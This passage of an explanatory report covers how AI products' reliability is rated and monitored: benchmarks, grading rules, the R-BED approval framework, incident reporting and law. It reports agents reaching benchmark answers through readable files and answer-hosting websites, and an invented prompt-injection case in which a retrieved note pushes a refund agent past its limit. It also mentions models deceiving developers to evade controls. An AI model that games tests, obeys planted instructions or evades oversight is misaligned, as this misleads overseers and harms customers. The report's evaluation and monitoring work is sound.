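Letter grades look less precise than percentages, but they have the same problem at the boundaries between grades. Suppose the rater gives a B when the top of the interval is below 4% and a C when it is between 4% and 10%. The refund agent gets a B and its rival gets a C, although the evidence doesn't show which is more reliable. Grading by the top of the interval does reward companies for allowing more checks, which is an advantage. If the refund agent had failed in 40 of 2,000 conversations, its failure rate would still be 2%, but the top of the interval would fall from 3.6% to 2.7%.

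If the rater applied the same limit every month, grades would often change when reliability had not. To earn a B, an agent can have at most 11 failures in 500. An agent whose true failure rate stayed at 2% would exceed that limit in about 30% of months.

The rater can therefore make a grade harder to lose than to earn. Under one such rule, the agent drops from a B to a C if at least 18 of the month's 500 conversations fail, and stays there until it earns the B again. An unchanged agent would lose its B by chance about once in six years. If its failure rate doubled to 4%, the rater would have about a 70% chance of catching the change at the first monthly check and about a 91% chance of catching it by the second. To react sooner, the rater could run a CUSUM on the same graded conversations.

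Serious failures need a stricter rule. The rater could suspend the grade after a single confirmed payment to the wrong person, because more people would be harmed before a rise became statistically clear. The grade should also lapse if the shop stops supplying conversations, or the shop could keep a good grade by refusing further checks.

A rating can be updated often and still be out of date. Suppose a rater publishes a 28-day average every day, and the true failure rate jumps from 2% to 4%. A week later, the published figure would be only about 2.5%, because three-quarters of the conversations behind it come from before the change. A buyer who saw today's date beside the figure could easily mistake it for today's failure rate.

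### Public ratings and how current they are

Princeton's agent dashboard ranks 15 agents using the four-dimensional scores described earlier. The top agent has an overall reliability of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%. The three most accurate agents, at 79% to 80%, rank second to fourth. Three agents tie at 0.84 for reliability. The researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals to catch unnoticed decline, but their latest update mainly added new models and corrected errors. The newest model on the dashboard dates from May 2026, so buyers can't use the dashboard to compare products released since.

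Google DeepMind launched a more recent ranking on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score counts a family only if the model gets all four right. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

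*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored just over 92%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The article concludes that the best model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong, but this misreads the score. If each of four attempts has a 98% chance of success, all four will succeed about 92% of the time, so the model probably gets about one question in fifty wrong. Even that rate applies to unusually awkward questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from a prompt that had made at least one of five earlier models fail.

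The ranking of the top models is also uncertain. The 544 prompts form only 136 families, so a score of 92.4% has a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 96%. Rojas notes that scores depend on how much computation each model uses per answer, and that the ranking could change as companies adjust those settings.

MLCommons's own rating, AILuminate, counts unsafe responses to dangerous requests. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), it uses over 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a benchmark of "risk and reliability", with five grades from poor to excellent. But a chatbot that refused every request would do very well on it, even though it would be useless to the shop.

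MLCommons has also designed a "maturity ladder" for agents, with a separate chart for each task, such as airline booking or selling new cars. The lower levels cover whether an agent can do the task and whether it stays within its supported tasks, and reliability comes higher up. Separate charts suit buyers better than a general grade because buyers can look up their own use. MLCommons admits that reasonable coverage would take immense effort.

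Some independent trackers rerun a coding agent on the same tasks every day to catch declines like the one users noticed in Claude Code. If a tracker uses 50 tasks and results vary between runs as much as GPT-5.5's did on τ-bench, chance alone could move the daily score by about seven points in either direction and the weekly average by nearly three. The tracker could detect a collapse within a day but would need weeks to confirm a small decline. Trackers also need steady funding, which DailyBench lacked.

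All these raters choose their own test questions. They can compare products under equal conditions, but their questions aren't a sample of what a particular shop's customers ask, so none of their scores measures how often a product fails in use.

### The proposed ISO/IEC standard

A common standard could at least make raters use the same terms. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Reliability of AI systems* (2024) describes proposed project 42118, on how to assess reliability statistically. It defines a system's reliability level much as engineers do and lists statistical models that assessors could fit to failure records, including the Weibull curve and several models of how software improves as programmers fix faults.

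In the California self-driving records, one type of curve fitted Waymo's and Cruise's data well, another fitted Pony AI's, and a third fitted Zoox's. A standard would need a rule for choosing the curve, because otherwise a company could pick the one that gives it the most favorable forecast.

The outline also excludes factual correctness from reliability assessment, yet it counts overlapping meetings proposed by a scheduling agent as a reliability failure. If the final standard keeps the exclusion, a chatbot could get a good rating for running smoothly even if it gives customers the wrong refund deadline. Most buyers would probably expect a reliability rating to cover such errors.

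Another example is more useful for companies that rent a model. The supplier always serves its latest version, and some updates change the output format and break the customer's product. One suggestion in the outline is to measure how often this happens. If there were three breaks in a year, at random times, the chance of a month without one would be about 78%. A rating could include this probability alongside the error rate, since format changes and errors need different remedies.

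Even experts can confuse the measures. The outline says that a bank's rule engine had a probability of 10⁻⁸ of running for an hour without failure. At a constant failure rate, that would mean about 18 failures an hour, even though the product had already passed extensive testing. The figure may be the probability of a failure within an hour, which would make the engine highly reliable.

### The chatbots that answered questions about voting

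NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics. The test was done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and 14% of all the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, so the overall figure describes none of these three products well. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

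The company replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. Programmers use that interface to build their own products, and it can lack instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to its consumer app. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

That answer considerably weakens Anthropic's explanation, because voters use the web interface. How conclusive it is depends on how many answers the nonprofit compared. With 100 answers from each interface and an error rate near one in three, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit from the safeguards. Because a voter needs the web figure and a company that builds a voting guide on Claude needs the developer figure, a rater should publish both, each with its own sample size.

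The products also changed during the campaign. A 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included registration, deadline and polling-place information compiled by the organization Democracy Works. A rating for all of October could therefore mix answers from before and after that change. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers, so Copilot's October figure may already be out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a test during which Google's AI changed its output format.

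Other groups tested election answers in 2026, but their results don't form a trend because they used different questions and definitions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but about 36% contained a factual error. Someone who compared the 90% from May with the 14% from October would see a large improvement that may not have happened.

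A rating for each state would need much more data. For its September analysis, ISD, a research organization that studies disinformation and extremism, collected 400 answers from each of six models, covering ten states. At an error rate of 14%, 400 answers give a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. If ISD spread the answers evenly, each model gave only 40 per state, which raises the margin to about 11 points. Voting rules differ by state, so a voter in Arizona would care most about the Arizona rating, which would be less certain than the overall one.

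### One number or several

The best argument for a single score is that buyers will use it. Few shop owners can weigh twelve measurements against one another, and those who can't may choose on price or reputation instead. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2025) combines calibration, robustness and uncertainty estimates into one Composite Reliability Score. It tests ten open models on five question sets and reports that the score gave stable rankings and revealed weaknesses that single measures missed. But a formula can give stable rankings and still put the wrong weight on what a particular buyer needs.

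Princeton's scores show how much the weights matter. On its overall measure, GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.5 Flash by 0.89 to 0.86 on airline customer service but trails it by 0.79 to 0.84 on GAIA. Gemini leads by 0.85 to 0.84 if the two benchmarks are weighted equally, but GPT-5.5 leads if customer service gets more than about 63% of the weight. The shop with the refund agent should probably prefer GPT-5.5, even though it ranks three places below Gemini overall.

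An average can also hide a high failure rate in one subject. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concern elections or voting. If a third of those failed and no others did, the overall failure rate would be only 0.17%. A general rating would look excellent even though thousands of people could be getting the wrong voting deadline.

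Rare, severe failures are the strongest reason not to combine every dimension into one score. Suppose two agents each score 0.84 for consistency, predictability and robustness. One never breaks a rule and scores 1 for safety. The other causes severe harm on 1% of tasks and scores 0.99. Their averages across all four dimensions are 0.8800 and 0.8775, which both round to 0.88. At a thousand tasks a day, the second agent would cause severe harm ten times daily. This is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a hard constraint.

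With this solution, buyers still have to check how often and how severely each agent breaks rules. The dashboard ranks agents by the total, so an agent can rank high despite breaking rules. The second-place agent broke at least one on about 6% of tasks. The separate safety score also uses an average that can hide how severe the violations were. It equals 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks therefore gets the same 0.99 as one with severe violations on 1%.

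A single number seems reasonable for frequent, fairly similar failures within one use case, such as wrong statements about refunds. Serious failures, such as sending money to strangers, should have their own counts and limits, and an agent that exceeds a limit should get no grade, however well it does otherwise. Buyers would still have a simple rating to read.

### Gaming and who pays the rater

Once customers choose products by a rating, companies have a reason to improve the rating directly. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

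Agents can cheat on a benchmark without anyone planning it. When Princeton's researchers audited their own test software, they found three ways agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark. The answer was in a file the agent could read, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and, because many tasks require web browsing, agents often went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The researchers have closed these routes, but an agent with web access may find others.

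Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their prompts, and insideHPC reports that the companies AILuminate rated had no advance knowledge of the prompts and no access to the model that graded the responses. A live rating can be gamed in a different way, because the operator holds the records. If the shop chose which 500 conversations to submit, it could leave out the angry ones, so the rater has to draw the sample from the full log. The shop could also route difficult customers to human staff before the agent replies, which would lower the agent's failure rate without improving the agent. The rating should therefore include the share of customers the agent handled.

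A company can also get a good score by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose it privately tests ten versions of an assistant that all have a true failure rate of 3%, grading 500 outputs from each. The luckiest version will typically show a rate just under 2%. If the company publishes only that result, the 95% interval beside it will be misleading, because it is calculated as if the company had run only one test. Hiring several raters and publishing only the most favorable rating has the same effect. Raters could prevent this by registering every test in advance and publishing all the results.

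The US regulator that gives cars crash-test stars buys its test cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. A rater of AI systems could similarly test them through an ordinary customer account. But a supplier can replace an AI model overnight, whereas a tested car stays much the same for years.

A narrow test can also lead companies to improve only what it measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing crashes in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating on both sides. An AI company could likewise improve its system's answers to the kinds of questions a rater is known to ask without improving its answers to similar ones.

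The main worry about credit ratings is that a company issuing a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, and can go to another agency if it expects a poor grade. According to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. Payment was only part of the reason, since the agencies had also underestimated how many loans would fail together. Raters of AI products could have both problems. Fifty assistants with good grades may all depend on one supplier's model, so a single faulty update could make them all worse on the same day.

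Several existing raters have ties to the companies they rate. Google DeepMind ranks its own models against its competitors'. Its best model came third, which is mild evidence of fairness, but the choice of questions can also affect the order. Kelly and colleagues selected difficult prompts using two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The selection may therefore have picked up fewer of the weaknesses peculiar to OpenAI's models, which took the top two places. Princeton's researchers disclose that they received computing credits from OpenAI and Google, a much weaker tie than a fee that depends on keeping the client happy.

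Technical safeguards can reduce the need for trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. In a double-blind test, the company can't study the questions beforehand and the rater can't copy the model. The rater would still have to check that the tested model is the one customers get, perhaps by comparing its outputs with those of the public service. Secure software also can't stop a company from dropping a rater whose grades it dislikes. A fixed contract or payment from a shared fund would give the rater more freedom to publish a downgrade.

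## Who monitors, and what a bad result should trigger

The people who notice a failure in an AI product often can't fix it. A rater can warn buyers by downgrading the product, but only the companies that make and run it can limit it, repair it or switch it off.

### From alarm to decision

Suppose an alarm sounds for the shop's refund agent because its failure rate seems to have doubled from 2% to 4%. The shop first has to confirm that the rise is real by checking that nobody has changed the grading rules or the judge model, then grading 500 new conversations. It can't reuse the conversations that set off the alarm, because they may contain an unlucky run of failures. If the shop takes 15 or more failures as confirmation, it will detect a real doubling about 90% of the time and wrongly confirm about 8% of false alarms.

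Failures continue while the shop waits for confirmation. At 2,000 conversations a day, a doubled failure rate means about 40 extra failures daily. That may be tolerable if the agent is misstating refund deadlines, but not if it is paying strangers. In the second case, the shop should limit the agent before confirming the problem. For example, staff could approve every payment while the agent continues to answer questions.

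Rolling back to the previous version is the quickest fix if the shop's own change caused the problem. It doesn't help if the refund policy has changed, and a shop that rents its model can't restore a version the supplier has withdrawn. In either case, the shop has to repair the agent, retest it and resume in stages, starting with a few customers.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for approving and monitoring AI systems, suggests default responses for cases where the possible harm is severe or irreversible:

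| What happens | Default response |
|---|---|
| The system causes the harm | Stop until someone has reviewed the case |
| A safeguard fails a retest | Refer to a higher authority, or stop if it was the only safeguard |
| Evidence for a safety claim expires | Treat the claim as unresolved, which rules out full approval |
| Near misses repeat | Repair and retest |
| Alerts exceed what reviewers can handle | Refer to a higher authority |

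An alarm reduces harm only if someone acts on it in time and the action works. Srivastava multiplies three probabilities:

share of harm avoided = d × t × c

Here d is the chance that the monitor detects a failure, t is the chance that someone intervenes in time, and c is the chance that a timely intervention contains the failure. With illustrative values of 70–90% for d and 60–80% for each of the others, monitoring would avoid only 25–58% of the harm. The formula assumes that the failures a monitor detects are as harmful as those it misses. If the monitor mostly catches harmless failures, the real benefit is smaller.

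The time available to respond to a bad result also depends on how widely people use the system. Ratiu and colleagues make this point about car fleets. Likewise, a chatbot with a million users does more harm per hour than the same chatbot with a thousand.

### Repairs and their measured effects

Reliability engineers handle failures through a loop called failure reporting, analysis and corrective action. Staff record each failure along with the product's version and operating conditions. They reproduce it, find the cause and fix it, and they close the report only after checking that the fix works. They also look for the same cause in other products.

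R-BED has a similar loop with six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. When the possible harm is serious, the team that made the fix can't verify it. The "learn" stage requires at least one change to the evaluation, such as adding a test case or withdrawing old evidence.

The cause of a bad result from a language model is often hard to find, and a fix is hard to limit to the problem. Replacing a faulty valve leaves the rest of a plant unchanged, but retraining a model to stop one kind of error can change its answers to unrelated questions. Srivastava therefore treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence. The same applies to upgrades that aren't meant to fix anything.

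A useless repair can look successful. If an agent has a steady failure rate of 2% but happens to fail 18 times in one month's 500 graded conversations, the shop should expect about ten failures the next month even if it changes nothing. A manager who changed the prompt in between would probably credit the new prompt for the drop.

The shop can avoid this mistake by running the old and new versions on the same fresh requests. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 500 requests, the new one fails on ten, and both fail on eight of the same requests. Then only the old version fails on 12 requests, and only the new one fails on two. If the versions were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If the shop had instead tested them on different sets of 500 requests, a gap as large as 20 to ten would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Using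 the same requests also shows the shop which two the repair may have broken.

Small tests can greatly exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, so the safeguard appears to prevent 96% of the harm. The supported claim falls to about 59% when the upper confidence limit for the harm rate with the safeguard is compared with the lower limit for the rate without it.

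### Approvals that lapse with their evidence

Companies traditionally prepare a safety case before release and seldom revise it. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which engineers would keep checking against operational data. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI, proposing a partly automated system that links claims to safety performance indicators and shows developers which parts of the argument need revision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still listed research questions about when and how to update a safety case after release.

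Under R-BED, published in November 2026, an AI system's approval can't outlast the evidence behind it. For the riskiest uses, the suggested maximum is 90 days. R-BED's Evidence Validity Register records which claim each piece of evidence supports, the exact configuration tested, when the evidence expires and which components it depends on.

When someone changes a component, the register shows how much evidence the change affects:

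| How far the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

A company therefore doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. But someone has to classify each change before knowing its effect, which is difficult when the system is a language model. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short might have looked like a patch, but it measurably reduced quality. Srivastava acknowledges that the register also doesn't track the combined effect of many small patches. A supplier's unannounced update isn't entered in the register unless monitoring detects it.

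Srivastava distinguishes four review activities:

| Activity | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or approval expires | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | From constantly to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a measurement has crossed its threshold |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when staff deliberately cause failures |
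| Reassessment after an event | After a change, incident, near miss or alarm | Whether particular evidence still holds |

Scheduled challenges matter because a monitor that raises no alerts may be broken. Human reviewers need testing too. Under R-BED, a company can count human review as a safeguard only after planting errors in a realistic workload and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

Srivastava illustrates the framework with invented data for a shop's refund agent. In three of 20 tests, a malicious note in a retrieved document makes the agent attempt a refund above its limit. A separate program blocks all 25 over-limit refunds that testers force the agent to attempt, but with so few trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% allowed for a pilot. After the shop adds a stronger check, an independent reviewer sees no failures in 60 attempts, which lowers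 the upper bound to 6%. The agent then gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests.

Full approval remains blocked because there is no evidence from live use that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund. It is unclear how much evidence would be enough, since no number of correct refunds can prove that the agent will never complete an unauthorised one.

R-BED is best read as a careful specification whose benefits are still unknown. Srivastava labels its register, monitoring schedule, safeguard levels and learning loop as unvalidated proposals. None of the framework's seven hypotheses has been tested, including that companies can keep these records at an acceptable cost and that directing effort towards the most serious consequences prevents more harm.

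### Who can see what

Responsibility for monitoring is hard to assign because each group sees a different part of the system. Vadlamani and colleagues compare how much access different auditors have, from a developer's own teams to ordinary users. The table below adds deployers, the companies that build a model into their products or services.

| Group | Usually sees | Often can't see |
|---|---|---|
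| Model developer | The model's internals and its own service's logs | What happens after an answer reaches a customer's product |
| Deployer | Its users' requests, its tools and its business records | The model's internals, or the same fault at other companies |
| User | The answer and often the harm | The cause, or how many others had the same problem |
| Regulator or hired auditor | Documents, logs and sometimes internals | Anything the company doesn't record or disclose |
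| Outside researcher | Answers to test prompts | Real conversations and internal logs |

Automated monitoring doesn't remove the need for users' reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The figure covers only detected incidents, so it doesn't show how many both people and monitors missed.

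Outsiders have the least information. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack the activity logs and system details that investigators need to find a cause. Developers can collect this information, but if they keep it private, outsiders can't check their conclusions. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, and nobody can recall every copy.

Monitoring work could be divided according to who has the relevant information. Deployers would measure failures in their own use and report them to the model's supplier. The supplier would announce changes and warn other deployers about shared faults, and users would have an easy way to report harm. Contracts would have to require deployers and suppliers to exchange this information, because neither can do its part alone.

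### The obstacles NIST found

The NIST review by Rao and colleagues leaves open who should monitor. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A reliability rating mostly concerns functionality, meaning whether the system still works as intended. Human factors, such as how people change their behaviour around AI, came up more often in the workshops than in the literature, so researchers may be neglecting them.

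Missing ground truth is a major obstacle to monitoring, as it is for medical AI. Workshop participants also worried that monitoring would expose private conversations. Reviewers, computing power and trained staff cost money, and a supplier has little reason to build monitoring tools if customers won't pay for them. Participants thought companies had weak incentives to report incidents, and some companies have reasons to hide them, such as the risk of lawsuits.

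Sharing information is difficult even for willing companies. Logs may contain personal data, and a supplier may have promised business customers not to disclose them. Participants didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

These findings come from notes of workshops in April and May 2025 and from papers released by June of that year. They show which problems practitioners recognised, but not how common or serious each one is.

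### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main monitoring duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

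The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Articles 72 and 73 concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before the new dates. Separately, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

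The definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. It excludes near misses and would not normally cover a chatbot misstating a refund deadline.

California's law on frontier AI covers only a few developers and very severe events. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the EU definition, California's includes one kind of event that causes no actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's law, which applies from 2027, adopts the same definition.

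A 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to keep monitoring "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using such a system if it doesn't meet the memo's minimum practices. By contrast, Srivastava notes that the guidance on models bank regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance it replaced called for ongoing monitoring and comparison with actual outcomes.

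None of these rules requires a company to measure and report a failure rate in use. The closest is Article 15 of the AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. It sets no numerical minimum, and providers can take the figure from tests before release. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that neither Article 72 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies how to analyse monitoring data. Two companies could therefore both comply while using methods whose results can't be compared. US aviation rules, by contrast, specify what counts as an engine shutdown and how many are acceptable per 1,000 hours.

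### Why incident databases can't supply failure rates

The number of reported incidents depends on how often a system causes harm per use, how much people use it and how likely someone is to report the harm. Mengesha and colleagues show how differently these three factors can change, using conversations in which Americans seek help from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a reply as harmful if it encourages thoughts of either or fails to discourage them.

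| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The database, built mostly from news reports, suggests a rapidly worsening problem. The estimates suggest that the total number of harmful replies rose because many more people sought help, even though each conversation became less likely to contain one.

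The estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond in the same way. The shares of harmful replies also come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so the true shares may be much lower in both years. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use rose, a 10% chance that harm per conversation rose, and a 32% chance that the data can't show whether it rose or fell.

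Self-driving cars allow a more direct check, because California requires companies to report both collisions and the miles their test cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. The study also sorted months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

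The database's incidents per mile driven appeared to fall, but chance could easily explain the decline. The database had also missed most collisions, which mileage data couldn't correct.

News coverage also favours famous companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study's sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. But ChatGPT also has far more users than most of its rivals and attracts more reporters, so a higher incident count doesn't mean it is less reliable.

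Reporting how much a system is used would help, but total requests are a poor denominator for the rate of a particular harm. If a chatbot's overall use doubles while its medical use grows fivefold, dividing medical incidents by all requests could make a steady failure rate appear 2.5 times as high. Companies would have to report use by broad purpose, and sorting conversations automatically would introduce some error. They may object that this reveals commercial secrets, but reporting use in wide ranges would hide much of the detail and still show large changes.

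*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which Srivastava wrote with Tanmay Sah, recommends getting audit data directly from companies that use AI instead of relying on public databases. Company records could include near misses, which news reports rarely cover. They are probably the best source for failure rates if outsiders can check a random sample. Otherwise a company could lower its published rate by recording fewer failures.

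### Cost and privacy

Compulsory monitoring would cost money and expose private conversations to reviewers. Both burdens are heavier, relative to traffic, for small companies, because the number of conversations that must be graded for a given margin of error hardly depends on the total unless the total is small. A company with 60,000 conversations a month could grade 500 of them, fewer than 1%. At ten minutes each, that would take about 83 hours, or roughly half a full-time job. A company with 600 conversations a month would have to grade about 270, nearly half, for the same margin of error. It would pay more than half as much as the larger company for a hundredth of the traffic.

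Small companies could spread the grading over several months or pool results with others using the same product. Pooling could hide a fault that affects only one company, such as an outdated refund policy, so each company would still need a few checks of its own. A regulator could also exempt low-risk uses, such as a bookshop chatbot's reading suggestions, where required grading would be hard to justify. A company whose agent prescribes drugs or moves money should probably treat monitoring as part of the cost of the product.

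Privacy is harder to protect because the most sensitive conversations are often the ones where mistakes matter most. Someone discussing suicide with a chatbot has strong reasons to want both privacy and a safe reply. A company can remove names before review, keep the judge model on its own servers and publish only totals. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that people may still be identifiable without their names, and totals can hide failures affecting a small group.

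A small random sample, deleted after grading, is easier to defend than a requirement to keep every conversation. But investigators need detailed logs when something goes wrong, so a company could keep encrypted records for a short period and open them only after a complaint or a confirmed alarm. This would still miss slow-moving harms, because the records might be gone by the time anyone complained.
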